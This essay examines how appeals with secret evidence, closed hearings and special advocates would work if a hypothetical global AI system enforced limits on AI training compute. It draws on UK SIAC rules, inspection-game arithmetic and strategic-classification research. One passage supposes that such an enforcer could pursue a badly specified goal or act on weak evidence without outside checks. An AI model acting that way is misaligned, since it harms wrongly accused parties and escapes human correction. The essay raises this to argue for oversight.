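# Secret evidence and closed procedures when a global AI enforcer must hide its detection methods

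## The accused, the enforcer and the method it keeps secret

Secret evidence is material that a court or other reviewing body uses to decide a case but withholds from the person the case concerns. Governments rely on it mostly in immigration, counter-terrorism and sanctions cases, where officials argue that disclosure would expose an informant or a surveillance technique. The practice conflicts with the old rule that a person who faces a penalty should know the accusation and have a chance to answer it. Courts and international bodies have developed several procedures to manage this conflict, and cryptographers have added some tools.

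The same conflict would arise if an AI system enforced a rule worldwide. Anyone it penalised would want to see the case against them, but disclosing it might help violators escape detection. No such system exists, so any lessons drawn from human courts are inferences.

The *enforcer* is the body or AI system that detects violations of a rule and imposes penalties or restrictions. The *appellant* is the person, firm or state that challenges the enforcer's action before a reviewing body. A *detection method* is the technique, sensor, source or model through which the enforcer learned of an alleged violation. *Open material* is evidence and argument that the appellant may see, and *closed material* is evidence and argument that the judge sees but the appellant does not. A *closed material procedure* is a hearing in which the judge may rely on closed material and which the appellant and the appellant's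 own lawyers cannot attend. The appellant may get a *gist*, a summary of the closed material that leaves out what must stay secret.

### Proposals for a global AI enforcer

Writers on advanced AI have imagined global enforcers for a quarter of a century, with very little about appeals. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Sysop", a benevolent superintelligence that would act as a single operating system for the Solar System. He had two worries about a future in which each community ran its own superintelligence. Sooner or later one of them would turn out to be an aggressor and overrun the others. And if defences became too strong for any aggressor, a community that tortured its own members would be safe behind them as well. A Sysop would deal with both problems by making the forbidden acts impossible. In Yudkowsky's illustration, a person can do anything with the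 matter he controls until he tries to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, at which point he gets an "illegal operation" error. (Yudkowsky called this picture incredibly anthropomorphic, and he left open whether a friendly AI would choose the arrangement at all.)

Such an error shows the person, at most, which act the Sysop blocked. Yudkowsky's account of the scenario includes no way for the person to contest the block. An appeal would also be difficult because the Sysop acts before the laser is finished, so a reviewer could examine only a prediction about what the person was going to build.

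Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed something more modest, an "AI Nanny" somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a huge number of robots. It would hold back dangerous technologies and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012) presented the idea as one way humanity might postpone or permanently prevent a "Singularity", the creation of AI far beyond human intelligence.

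Two of the nanny's built-in goals come close to a right of appeal. It would be strongly inhibited from taking actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them in advance, and it would have a mandate to listen with an open mind when thoughtful humans suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals. Neither would do much to help a single firm that disputes the facts. Most people will never hear of the firm, and the nanny could interpret its goals correctly and still target the wrong building. Goertzel also conceded that the nanny might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded.

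*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the fullest picture of day-to-day enforcement. It considers what would follow if some future invention let almost anyone cause mass destruction. One response would be policing good enough to stop practically every attempt. In a vignette called the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI algorithms classify the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects, and relay the feed to a human officer if they detect suspicious activity. The officer can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. In a small fraction of cases, the wearer refuses to stop after repeated warnings and faces arrest or another penalty. Bostrom calculated that if the system's cost fell to about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world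 for less than 1% of global GDP.

So the wearer does get a kind of hearing before the penalty. Other people and AI systems watch the officers for abuse. The vignette includes no appeal afterwards, but Bostrom said he would discuss almost none of the downsides of such policing, so the omission doesn't show that appeals are unnecessary. The secrecy is also only partial, since the wearer knows about the cameras but not which gesture set off the algorithm.

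### A human-run version

The closest thing to a detailed rulebook is a draft treaty that leaves enforcement to people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone, anywhere, from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as an AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which, under an earlier name, published Yudkowsky's Sysop. They accept that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

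Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what an AI can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it. The draft therefore limits the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. A separate hardware limit requires any cluster of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s to be in a declared, monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. The hardware limit makes the training limit enforceable because, at full rated speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 would need less than twelve days. Scher and colleagues offer all these numbers as best guesses, open to revision.

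A mistaken finding under this draft treaty could have serious consequences. Possible responses include extra monitoring, sanctions, the surrender of hardware and, as a last resort, sabotage or a military strike on the site. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so an accused firm can't defend itself by pleading harmless intentions. The firm has to show that the alleged run never happened, was smaller than claimed, or had permission. It would also need a government to take up its case, since only states can bring disputes under the draft.

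### The data-centre case

Suppose an AI system took over enforcing a rule like this one, and a firm could appeal. The enforcer accuses the firm of using undeclared chips for a training run of 3×10²⁴ FLOP. That is three times the limit, and about the size of the run that produced DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. The run would take five weeks on 1,000 H100s at full rated speed, and longer in practice. The enforcer orders the firm to give up the chips and bars it from operating any others.

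The firm replies that the machines were running a climate simulation. If that is true, the training charge fails, because a conventional climate simulation trains no AI, and the draft agreement permits climate modelling anyway. The undeclared chips still break the separate hardware rule, but that is a less serious violation. The firm asks how the enforcer knows that the load was training, and the enforcer refuses to say.

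This refusal hurts the firm because the right defence depends on the evidence against it. Scher and colleagues list eleven ways to find and register hidden chips, among them satellite images of waste heat, power consumption, sales records, sting operations and whistleblowers. Most of these show that the chips exist but reveal much less about what they are calculating, which is the only thing in dispute, so the enforcer presumably has other evidence. If the enforcer inferred training from fluctuations in the site's power draw, the firm's engineers could run the climate model again and see whether it produces the same fluctuations. If a former employee reported the run, the firm might be able to show that she left before the chips arrived. If the enforcer intercepted files, they might belong to a different customer in the same building. Each of these defences is fairly easy if the firm knows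 which one it needs. Otherwise it has to prove that it did no training, most likely by handing over five weeks of logs that the enforcer may suspect it of forging.

### What exactly is secret

"Secret evidence" is a loose phrase, and in the data-centre case it could refer to five separate things.

The enforcer could keep the rule itself secret. If it never published the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the firm would have had no way to obey it, and an appeal probably could not fix that. The enforcer could instead keep the allegation secret and tell the firm only that it has lost its chips. The firm could not then even point to the climate simulation in its defence, because it would not know that anyone suspected it of training. Or the enforcer could disclose the allegation but withhold the evidence (the power readings, the images, the files), in which case the firm could deny the charge but would struggle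 to rebut it.

A human informant might also need protection. An engineer who reported her employer could face retaliation, and her exposure might discourage others from coming forward. The draft agreement therefore protects whistleblowers' identities, and it also offers them asylum. A reviewing body can sometimes give the appellant the content of a report without the informant's name, but this won't hide her identity if only three people in the firm knew about the run.

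The last item is the technique behind the evidence, and disclosing it could do harm well beyond the case. Evidence about one site over five weeks loses most of its value to violators when the case ends. Exposing an informant does grave harm, but mainly to her and the people around her. A technique that recognises training from, say, a pattern in power consumption may work in thousands of cases, as long as operators don't know about it. Telling one appellant could amount to telling all of them, since the firm and its lawyers can't unlearn what they have read, and the firm may be tempted to break the rule next year. A judge who weighs this harm against one firm's interest will therefore tend to side with secrecy, even when that interest is large.

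That comparison is incomplete, though, because a flaw in the technique recurs just as often. If the detector mistakes one popular climate model for AI training, every laboratory that runs the model risks the same false accusation. Each laboratory sees only its own case, so only the enforcer can notice the pattern. Even a *false positive rate* (the share of innocent cases that a detector wrongly flags) of one in a thousand would produce about 20 wrongful accusations if the detector were applied once to 20,000 law-abiding sites. The harm of exposing the technique should therefore be weighed against the interests of everyone it might wrongly flag, most of whom are not in the courtroom.

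An AI enforcer would probably make both effects larger, because a single system might apply the same model to every data centre in the world, while national agencies use different tools and make different mistakes.

### Why the accused should see the case

The most practical argument for disclosure is that it prevents errors. The accused usually knows things that the enforcer doesn't, such as which other tenants share the building or how much the climate model adds to the electricity bill. A judge who hears only the enforcer has no good way of noticing what is missing. But a guilty firm can use the same disclosure to invent a story that fits the evidence, and some do. A reviewing body can reduce this danger by taking the firm's account and logs before disclosing the evidence, though this doesn't stop the firm from learning how to avoid detection next time.

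A second argument is about respect. An authority that punishes people owes them a reason, whether they are guilty or innocent, so the argument would hold even for an enforcer that never made mistakes. It has only modest weight in the data-centre case, because the accused is a firm, which has no dignity to injure (though its employees do). It would matter much more in Bostrom's world of neck-worn cameras, where the accused are individual people.

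Disclosure also restrains power. An enforcer that never has to disclose its grounds for acting can act on weak evidence or shut down a competitor of whoever controls it. Someone a national agency treats this way can sometimes leave the country or appeal to opinion abroad, but no country is outside a worldwide enforcer's reach.

Yudkowsky and Goertzel would both dispute how far this last argument applies to an AI. Yudkowsky argued that evolution gave humans in particular a tendency to abuse power, and Goertzel likewise treated "power corrupts" as a statement about human psychology. Even if they are right, the people who build, instruct and maintain the enforcer would still be human, and an AI with no desire for power could still pursue a badly specified goal. An outsider who sees only the penalties can't distinguish a sound enforcer from a corrupted or mistaken one, so there is still a case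 for some outside check.

Someone other than the accused can sometimes check the enforcer. An independent judge who sees everything can restrain it, and a stand-in for the accused can look for mistakes, which is roughly the job of a *special advocate*, a security-cleared lawyer who sees the closed material and argues for the excluded party. Respect for the accused is harder to delegate, because the person who bears the penalty is still left without an explanation. The advocate is also at a disadvantage in finding errors because, unlike the firm, she has never run its climate model.

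## What an enforcer loses when its detection method is known

The enforcer's case for secrecy depends on the plausible assumption that disclosure would lead to more violations. In a simple model, however, disclosure can reduce detection without eliminating deterrence.

### When breaking the rule pays

Consider a firm that is deciding whether to break the rule. Getting away with it is worth *G*. If the enforcer detects the violation, which happens with probability *p*, the firm loses the gain and pays a penalty *P*. On average, then, violating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pP*, while complying is worth zero. Violation doesn't pay when the first quantity is below zero, which rearranges to

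*p* > *G*/(*G* + *P*).

Game theorists call this kind of model an inspection game. (Fuller versions also let the inspector choose how often to look.)

If *G* is 10 and *P* is 90, in any unit, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.10. Suppose the detection method catches 30% of violations while it is secret, so a violator loses 20 on average. The enforcer then discloses the method during an appeal, and violators adapt. If detection falls to 0.05, a violator gains 5 on average and deterrence is gone. If it falls to 0.15, a violator still loses 5 on average. The enforcer would catch a smaller share of violators, but any firm that did this calculation would still comply, so deterrence never depended on the secrecy. An enforcer that wants secrecy to preserve deterrence should therefore have to show that detection would fall below the threshold, not just that it would fall.

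Adapting also costs money. A firm that wants to hide its waste heat from satellites has to pay to put the heat somewhere else. In the example, a violator who knows the method gains 5 on average before paying for the disguise, so a disguise that costs more than 5 makes the violation unprofitable again. The enforcer could also restore deterrence by raising the penalty, which would have to exceed 190 at a detection probability of 0.05. But innocent firms that the detector flags would pay the higher penalty too, and raising a fine beyond everything a firm owns has no further effect.

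Penalizing those innocent firms also weakens deterrence, because obeying the rule then protects a firm less well. If the detector has a false positive rate *q*, a law-abiding firm loses *qP* on average, and the condition becomes *p* > (*G* + *qP*)/(*G* + *P*). A false positive rate of one in a thousand barely changes the threshold, but a rate of 5% raises it from 0.10 to 0.145.

### Deterring violators and catching them

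Deterrence depends on how likely firms think they are to be caught, which may differ from the real probability. If a new satellite technique finds 30% of hidden training runs but firms think the risk is 5%, the enforcer will catch a good number of violators but deter very few. A method that nobody has heard of won't deter firms, at least until the penalties attract attention. To deter firms, the enforcer should want them to know how often it finds violations, and it could publish its success rate while keeping the technique secret. Firms might suspect a bluff, but penalties that survived an independent appeal would make the claim easier to believe.

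Secrecy about the technique does more to catch violators than to deter them. Some violators will ignore the odds because the prize is so large. For a government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance, *G* might be 900 against the same penalty of 90, which puts the threshold at about 0.91. A detection rate of 0.30 was already too low to deter that government, so a fall to 0.15 makes no difference to deterrence. But the enforcer would now miss eight or nine out of ten such projects instead of seven. If the forbidden invention might kill everyone, one more miss could outweigh anything an appellant stands to lose.

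This is a serious argument for secrecy, but it is awkward for the enforcer, because a method that misses seven projects in ten would not prevent the catastrophe by itself.

### Methods that work in public

The police at Los Angeles International Airport can't check every road into the airport, and anyone who watches a fixed timetable can plan around it. In August 2007 they began a trial of ARMOR, a program that places checkpoints at random, and from November they also used it to assign dog patrols to terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) models the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower chooses the best reply to it. The program calculates the best odds for each checkpoint, assuming that an attacker may know those odds.

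A leader may even benefit from committing to a strategy that the other side can see. Pita and colleagues give a small example in which the leader chooses A or B and the follower chooses C or D. Without commitment, the leader plays A, the follower plays C, and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to B, the follower switches to D and the leader gets 3. If the leader instead commits to choosing between A and B by coin toss, the follower still prefers D, and the leader gets 3.5 on average.

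The police only have to hide the day's draw, which is useless to an attacker the next day. A driver who appealed against a search could learn how the whole program works, and if a future attacker heard about it, the police would already have allowed for everything the attacker learned.

An AI enforcer could presumably inspect declared data centres in the same way. With the numbers above, and assuming inspections never miss, it would have to visit each site with a probability just over 0.10 during a run. For 20,000 sites and five-week runs, that means more than 2,000 visits every five weeks. The lottery would also cover only sites the enforcer knows about, and the firm in the data-centre case is accused of using undeclared chips.

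Cryptographers have a more general rule. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay safe even if the enemy obtains the whole system, as long as the key remains secret. An army can change a key quickly, but replacing a cipher takes much longer, and too many people know how a cipher works for it to stay secret forever. An enforcer that followed this rule would keep secret only what it can easily replace, such as the date of an inspection or the position of a sensor.

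Some detection methods have no part that the enforcer can replace once they are exposed. Suppose the enforcer recognises training by a ripple in the power supply, and a cheap filter removes the ripple. Violators who learn this can install the filter, and the enforcer can't change anything to make the method work again. It therefore has a much stronger case for secrecy here than it would for random inspections.

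Other methods work only if people know about them. The US Senate has passed a bill, described in *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, that would pay people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines. The reward can't motivate an engineer who has never heard of it. The bill promises informants confidentiality, so only their identities stay secret.

Violators can still prepare for a public method. In March 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send AI servers to China. Prosecutors say the group filled warehouse space with thousands of dummy servers, Jacobs reports in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*. The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, according to Fortune (2026). If the allegation is true, a surprise visit might not have exposed the scheme,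 because the dummies would have been there on any date and the inspector would have had to test the machines to identify them.

### When secrecy makes the detector worse

Research on *strategic classification* suggests that secrecy can hurt an enforcer's own accuracy. Researchers in this field study classifiers (programs that sort cases into groups such as "approve" and "deny") when the people being classified can alter their data to get a better result.

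*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that expects loan applicants to make their finances look better and therefore sets a stricter approval rule. Creditworthy applicants can see how to meet the rule if it is public, but if it is secret they have to guess it from the results of people they know, and some guess wrong. The paper defines the *price of opacity* as the bank's error rate when applicants have to guess the rule, minus its error rate when they know it. If the price is positive, the bank would classify applicants more accurately by publishing the rule.

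Even a small error in guessing where a secret bar lies changes the result for many applicants, because those who alter their data do no more than they have to and so bunch up right at the bar. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone whose result changes would pass if the rule were public and fails when it is secret. Some of these people are bad risks, and the bank is right to reject them. The public rule would have approved them by mistake, so their number can't exceed the public rule's total errors. If the affected group is more than twice as large as that total, most of its members must be creditworthy, and secrecy makes the bank less accurate.

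Ghalme and colleagues tested this on 20,222 loan records from the lending site Prosper, with simulated applicants who learned the rule from past decisions. Hiding the rule raised the classifier's error by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few decisions, and still by about 4 points when they had seen 4,096.

This result gives an enforcer only limited reason to disclose its method, because hiding a rule can sometimes help. The bank in the study also designed its rule for applicants who knew it and then hid it, so a detector designed to be secret might do better. Most importantly, the result depends on honest people being able to use the information. A climate laboratory that knew which power pattern looks like AI training could avoid a false accusation by rescheduling its jobs or warning the enforcer beforehand. If a violator could fake the innocent pattern just as easily,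 disclosure would probably do more harm than good.

Secrecy can also lead an enforcer to make more mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that hides its current rule while people respond to a weighted average of its past rules. Their behaviour becomes harder to anticipate because they are responding to rules no longer in force, and in the worst case this multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes. If each rule carries 90% as much weight as the one that came after it, memory alone can multiply mistakes by about ten. This is an upper bound, and a typical case may be much milder.

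Some of this research favours partial disclosure. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), the decision-maker can publish a set of possible rules that includes the real one. In one of the paper's examples, a disguise costs an unqualified person three quarters of what passing is worth to her. If she knows the rule and the disguise works against it, she will use it. If she knows only that the rule is one of two equally likely ones, and the disguise works against just one of them, she won't use it, because a half chance of passing is worth less than the disguise costs.

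Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, had a computer learn the set along with the rule. On artificial data, full disclosure gave 88.4% accuracy, a set of two rules gave 94.5% and a set of three gave 99.2%. The data suited the approach unusually well. Hikri and Rosenfeld also assumed that people alter their data only if certain to pass under every rule in the set, but a violator willing to gamble would behave differently.

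In the data-centre case, the enforcer could tell the firm that its evidence came from power readings, a former employee or intercepted files, without saying which. The firm could then prepare a defence to each instead of proving that it did no training. A future violator would have to guard against all three methods.

### What a ruling gives away

An enforcer that discloses nothing can still reveal its method through the outcomes of its cases. Ghalme and colleagues mention a project in Germany that collected samples from the public to reconstruct the secret formula of SCHUFA, a credit-scoring system. Violators could similarly collect rulings on appeals to work out how the enforcer detects violations.

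Information theory limits how much violators could learn from rulings. A ruling with *k* possible outcomes reveals at most log₂ *k* bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes/no question with equally likely answers. A yes/no ruling therefore reveals at most one bit, enough to halve a list of candidates. Ten such rulings can shrink the list by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so ten well-chosen appeals could identify the enforcer's method from a list of 1,000 that it might be using.

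In practice it would take more, because that figure assumes that each appeal splits the remaining candidates in half, for instance because the appellant had shielded its site against half of them, and that the result depends on nothing else. Real appeals also depend on the quality of the lawyers and the facts. If appellants win only one case in twenty, results are so predictable that a ruling provides about 0.29 bits on average, and identifying one method in 1,000 would take at least around 35 rulings. Elimination also works only for methods on the list. If violators have never thought of the technique the enforcer uses, they can learn that it isn't on their list, but not what it is.

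Penalties also leak information, even before anyone appeals. Suppose a smuggling network masks the power draw at one site and the heat at another, and the enforcer detects only the first site. The network can guess that the enforcer looks for heat. Dismissing an appeal without giving reasons may reveal little more. Written reasons are far more dangerous, since a single sentence can reveal the method. A reviewing body that wants to limit leaks will therefore be tempted to give short reasons or none, which leaves appellants with little or no explanation of why they lost.

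A worldwide AI enforcer would probably give away its detection method faster than a national agency would, since every appeal in every country could reveal something about the same detector. A determined state could set up shell companies to bring more appeals. The enforcer could make each appeal less revealing by using several methods at once. The reviewing body could also publish its rulings in batches, though an innocent firm that had to wait for the batch would lose the use of its chips in the meantime.

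### The mosaic theory

Officials have long made a similar argument without the arithmetic. According to the *mosaic theory*, pieces of information that are harmless on their own can reveal a secret when an adversary combines them. US agencies use the theory to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records. In the first detailed study of the theory, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), David Pozen found that agencies relied on it more aggressively after the 11 September 2001 attacks. He considered the theory "essentially valid" but thought that agencies had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable and open to abuse, and he urged judges to examine claims based on it more closely.

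Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, observed that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact but is usually offered as an argument. The argument has no natural limit, because any document, even a staff rota, might be the missing piece. A judge can't easily check, because she doesn't know which pieces the adversary already has. An interview in Defense Media Network with Davis, a former director of the National Freedom of Information Coalition, centred on the same complaint, that the theory is ambiguous enough for a government to withhold whatever it considers dangerous.

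Counting the bits of information a document reveals could make the argument easier to test. A reviewing body could ask the enforcer which methods violators already suspect, and how many of those the disputed document would rule out. A document that cuts the list from four methods to one reveals the secret, while one that cuts it from 1,000 to 900 does little harm by itself. But 66 documents that each removed a tenth of the remaining list would cut it from 1,000 to about one. The mosaic theory is right at least that small disclosures add up, so the reviewing body would need to keep a running total across all appeals.

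An AI enforcer might be able to keep such a total, which would be hard for a human agency with thousands of cases. But the total would depend on the enforcer's own estimate of what violators already know. An enforcer that exaggerated the danger, or was too cautious, could still cite the total to justify withholding almost anything.

### Trackers in chip shipments

One current detection method became public without the enforcer's consent. In August 2025, Reuters reported that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in some shipments of AI chips that they thought smugglers might divert to China. Maritime Professional's *Uncle Sam is Watching* (2025) carries the full report, which relies on unnamed sources. The Federal Bureau of Investigation and Homeland Security Investigations declined to comment. Two people in the supply chain described a 2024 shipment of Dell servers with large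 trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

Smugglers knew to look for trackers before journalists reported on them. Two China-based resellers told Reuters that they regularly searched diverted servers for trackers, and in a separate criminal case, an affidavit quoted a message warning one of the defendants to look carefully for one. Reuters also found a court decision about a 1985 shipment of export-controlled equipment, in which customs officers had installed a tracking device in the crate at a Houston airport. Agents apparently still found the method worth using some forty years later, even though a court had described it in an open ruling.

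Kerckhoffs's principle helps explain this. Smugglers know that trackers exist, but not which shipments contain them or whether they have found the last one. Searching also takes time. But this is only one method, and it survived disclosure. Techniques that became useless after a court described them would leave less evidence. Reuters couldn't determine how often agents had used the trackers, and without detection rates from before and after a disclosure, nobody can say which side of the deterrence threshold the trackers fall on.

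Chip controls as a whole fail to deter many smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that around a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, comes from smuggled chips. Hidden trackers may have led to arrests, but the perceived risk has evidently stayed below *G*/(*G* + *P*) for a large part of the market.

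The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are, and every smuggler would know about the method. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), the options include site inspections, sworn statements by companies, and a signal the chip sends to report its position when it connects. Infobae, citing *MIT Technology Review*, describes the signal as the hardest of these to evade. In December 2026, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bill cleared the last approval it needed to be included in the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass.

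A smuggler could presumably keep the chips offline, but a long gap in the signal would give inspectors a reason to visit. A firm accused because of such a signal could see the reading and dispute it, since the enforcer would have no secret method to protect. But the signal would not settle the data-centre case, where the dispute is about what the chips were computing.

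## How a closed hearing runs, step by step

If an enforcer has a detection method worth hiding, a reviewing body needs a way to hear appeals without exposing the method. Britain has held closed hearings for this purpose since the late 1990s, under published rules that cover each stage. Parliament introduced them after a case in which the accused had almost no hearing.

### The Chahal case

Karamjit Singh Chahal, an Indian citizen who had lived in Britain since 1971, was a leading figure in its Sikh community. In August 1990 the Home Secretary decided to deport him on national security grounds, and the authorities detained him. Because of those grounds, he had no right of appeal and could only put his case to an advisory panel chaired by a senior judge.

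The Home Office sent Chahal an outline of its allegations, including that he had supplied money and equipment to terrorists in Punjab and helped plan attacks in several countries. It did not tell him what evidence it had or where the evidence came from. He could speak to the panel and call witnesses, but he could not bring a lawyer, and nobody told him what the panel advised the Home Secretary to do.

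In *Case of Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain had violated three of Chahal's rights, including the right to have a court review his detention. By then he had been in custody for more than six years. Parliament responded in 1997 with an Act that created the Special Immigration Appeals Commission (SIAC). SIAC hears appeals when a minister certifies that an immigration or citizenship decision rests on national security or other public interest grounds, and it decides them itself instead of advising the minister. It still sits, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Special Immigration Appeals Commission* page lists cases up to March 2026.

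SIAC would never hear a dispute about a data centre. But suppose the AI enforcer's reviewing body had copied SIAC's rules, and the firm accused of the banned training run appealed.

### Two versions of the enforcer's case

The UK Government set out the procedure in *The Special Immigration Appeals Commission (Procedure) Rules 2003* (2003) and has amended it several times. In the version in force from April 2015, rule 8 gives an appellant in Britain ten working days to appeal, or five if he is detained. Rule 9 requires him to state his grounds, and under rule 11 he needs permission to change them later. The firm therefore has to choose its defence, the climate simulation, while it knows only what the enforcer's order alleges.

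The government must then file the evidence it relies on and any material it knows of that hurts its case or helps the appellant (rule 10). It can object to showing the appellant some of this, and whatever it holds back becomes closed material under rule 37. If it can write a version of the closed material that is safe to disclose, it must give that version to the appellant. *Practice Note for Proceedings before SIAC* (Flaux, 2016), issued by SIAC's chairman, allowed the government 21 days from the notice of appeal to serve its first papers. These include a list of the issues and a summary of the advice the minister acted on, each in an open and a closed form.

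The firm's open papers might contain sales records for the chips and a satellite image of the building's waste heat. The closed papers contain the power readings and an explanation of the ripple that the detector uses to recognise training. The firm learns from the open papers how the enforcer can prove that the chips exist, but not why it thinks they were training a model.

### The special advocate

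The government can't rely on closed material unless the appellant has a special advocate (rule 37). Under rule 34, the minister tells a law officer, one of the government's senior lawyers, about the appeal, and the law officer appoints the advocate. The advocate may talk freely to the appellant until she receives the closed papers. After that, she needs SIAC's permission to discuss the case with him (rule 36).

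Flaux expected that at least one advocate in each case would have to see closed material from the outset, so the advocate's free conversation with the firm may take place before the firm has read even the open papers. The firm can tell her about its climate model, the other tenants and the engineer who left on bad terms, but it won't know which of these matters. She will learn that from the closed material a few days later, when she can no longer ask the firm about it.

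### The dispute over what to open

The advocate first tries to get as much material as possible moved from the closed papers into the open ones. She and the government's lawyers discuss it item by item and list any disagreements for SIAC to decide. SIAC then holds a hearing without the appellant or his lawyers, unless the advocate drops her challenge or both sides agree to a decision on paper (rule 38).

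At that hearing, SIAC does not weigh the government's need for secrecy against the appellant's need to know. If it considers that disclosure would be contrary to the public interest, it must keep the material closed, however badly the appellant needs it. Rule 4 defines the public interest broadly, to include national security, international relations, the detection of crime and "any other circumstances" in which disclosure is likely to do harm. SIAC must then consider whether to order a summary, which can't contain anything harmful either. (Human rights law sometimes requires the government to disclose a minimum all the same.)

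If SIAC rules against the government, the government can still refuse to disclose the material. SIAC can then forbid the government to rely on it or, if the material might help the appellant, order the government to make concessions.

In the data-centre case, the advocate might accept that the ripple must stay secret but argue that the firm should know the evidence came from power readings. If she wins, the firm can rerun its climate model and submit its own readings. If she loses, the firm learns nothing new and might not hear what she asked for.

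### Open and closed hearings

The appellant files his own evidence, and the government must then search for further material that might help him (rule 10A). Flaux wanted appellants to set out their full case in writing and warned that SIAC might limit the issues if they didn't. But he acknowledged that an appellant "may be in ignorance of most or all of the key allegations against him". A firm in that position has to pay to answer every accusation it can imagine.

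At the open hearing the firm can call its engineers and cross-examine the enforcer's witnesses about the chips. If SIAC considers it necessary to prevent harmful disclosure, it then sends the firm and its lawyers out (rule 43), and the advocate cross-examines the remaining witnesses. SIAC may accept evidence that an ordinary court would not admit (rule 44), such as hearsay from an informant.

The firm knows when the closed hearing takes place, because SIAC must normally notify even a party who can't attend (rule 41). Flaux also requires the government and the advocate to tell the appellant's lawyers the nature and purpose of each closed step, as far as secrecy allows. So the firm might be told that a technical witness gave evidence about the detector, but not that he claimed no climate model could produce such a ripple. The firm's engineers might be able to disprove that claim in an afternoon.

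### Two judgments

SIAC gives the appellant an open judgment, a written decision with as many of its reasons as it can safely disclose. If that leaves anything out, SIAC also gives the government and the advocate a closed judgment with its full reasons (rule 47). The advocate can ask SIAC to move passages from the closed judgment into the open one. Before the appellant sees the open judgment, the government has five working days to ask for changes to it on secrecy grounds (rule 48).

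A second, closed judgment lets the judge explain her reasoning in full without revealing the detection method. A higher court with access to the closed papers can check that reasoning. The firm may learn only that SIAC considered closed material and found that training took place. It can seek permission to appeal on a question of law, but because it can't read the closed reasons, it would have to rely on the advocate to find a legal error in them.

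### The alternative of excluding the evidence

SIAC handles a narrow class of cases. In ordinary lawsuits, British courts protected secrets through *public interest immunity*, a rule that excludes sensitive evidence so that neither side may rely on it. Under this rule, the judge does weigh the need for secrecy against the need for justice.

Under immunity, the AI enforcer would have to either reveal the ripple or argue from the sales records and the satellite image alone. With only those, it would probably lose if it had to prove the training charge. Under SIAC's rules, by contrast, the enforcer can keep evidence from the firm and still use that evidence to win.

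But immunity can also hurt the firm. Suppose the enforcer's files include a test in which the detector mistook running a climate model for training an AI. If the judge excluded that document, the firm would lose its best evidence, and no advocate could use it for the firm.

The UK Supreme Court compared the two approaches in *Al Rawi and others v The Security Service and others* (2011). The claimants sued MI5 and other parts of the state for damages, accusing them of complicity in their detention and ill-treatment abroad, including at Guantánamo Bay. The government wanted to file a closed defence that only the judge and special advocates would see. It said it might have to consider immunity for as many as 140,000 documents, which could take three years, and might then be unable to defend itself because the judge had excluded the evidence it needed.

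The parties settled before the Supreme Court heard the case, but the judges ruled anyway because the question was important. A majority rejected the government's appeal (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2011). Lord Dyson, who gave the lead judgment, accepted that courts can adapt their own procedures but held that they can't take away a party's basic right to know the case and the evidence against it and to respond. He thought this far more serious than excluding the public, because a party in a private hearing keeps all its rights. Only Parliament could introduce closed trials in ordinary civil cases.

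### The Justice and Security Act 2013

Parliament did so two years later in the Justice and Security Act 2013. Section 6 lets a court declare that a party to a civil case may apply to use closed material. The court must find that a party would otherwise have to disclose material damaging to national security, and that a declaration is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. Under section 7, the court must keep the declaration under review and may revoke it if it no longer serves those interests. Under section 8, the party applies to withhold particular documents, and the court must agree if disclosure would damage national security.

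A judge can therefore consider fairness when deciding whether to allow a closed procedure in the case at all, but not when deciding whether to keep a particular document closed. Under the Act, unlike SIAC's rules, harm to international relations or to crime detection is not enough by itself to justify keeping material closed.

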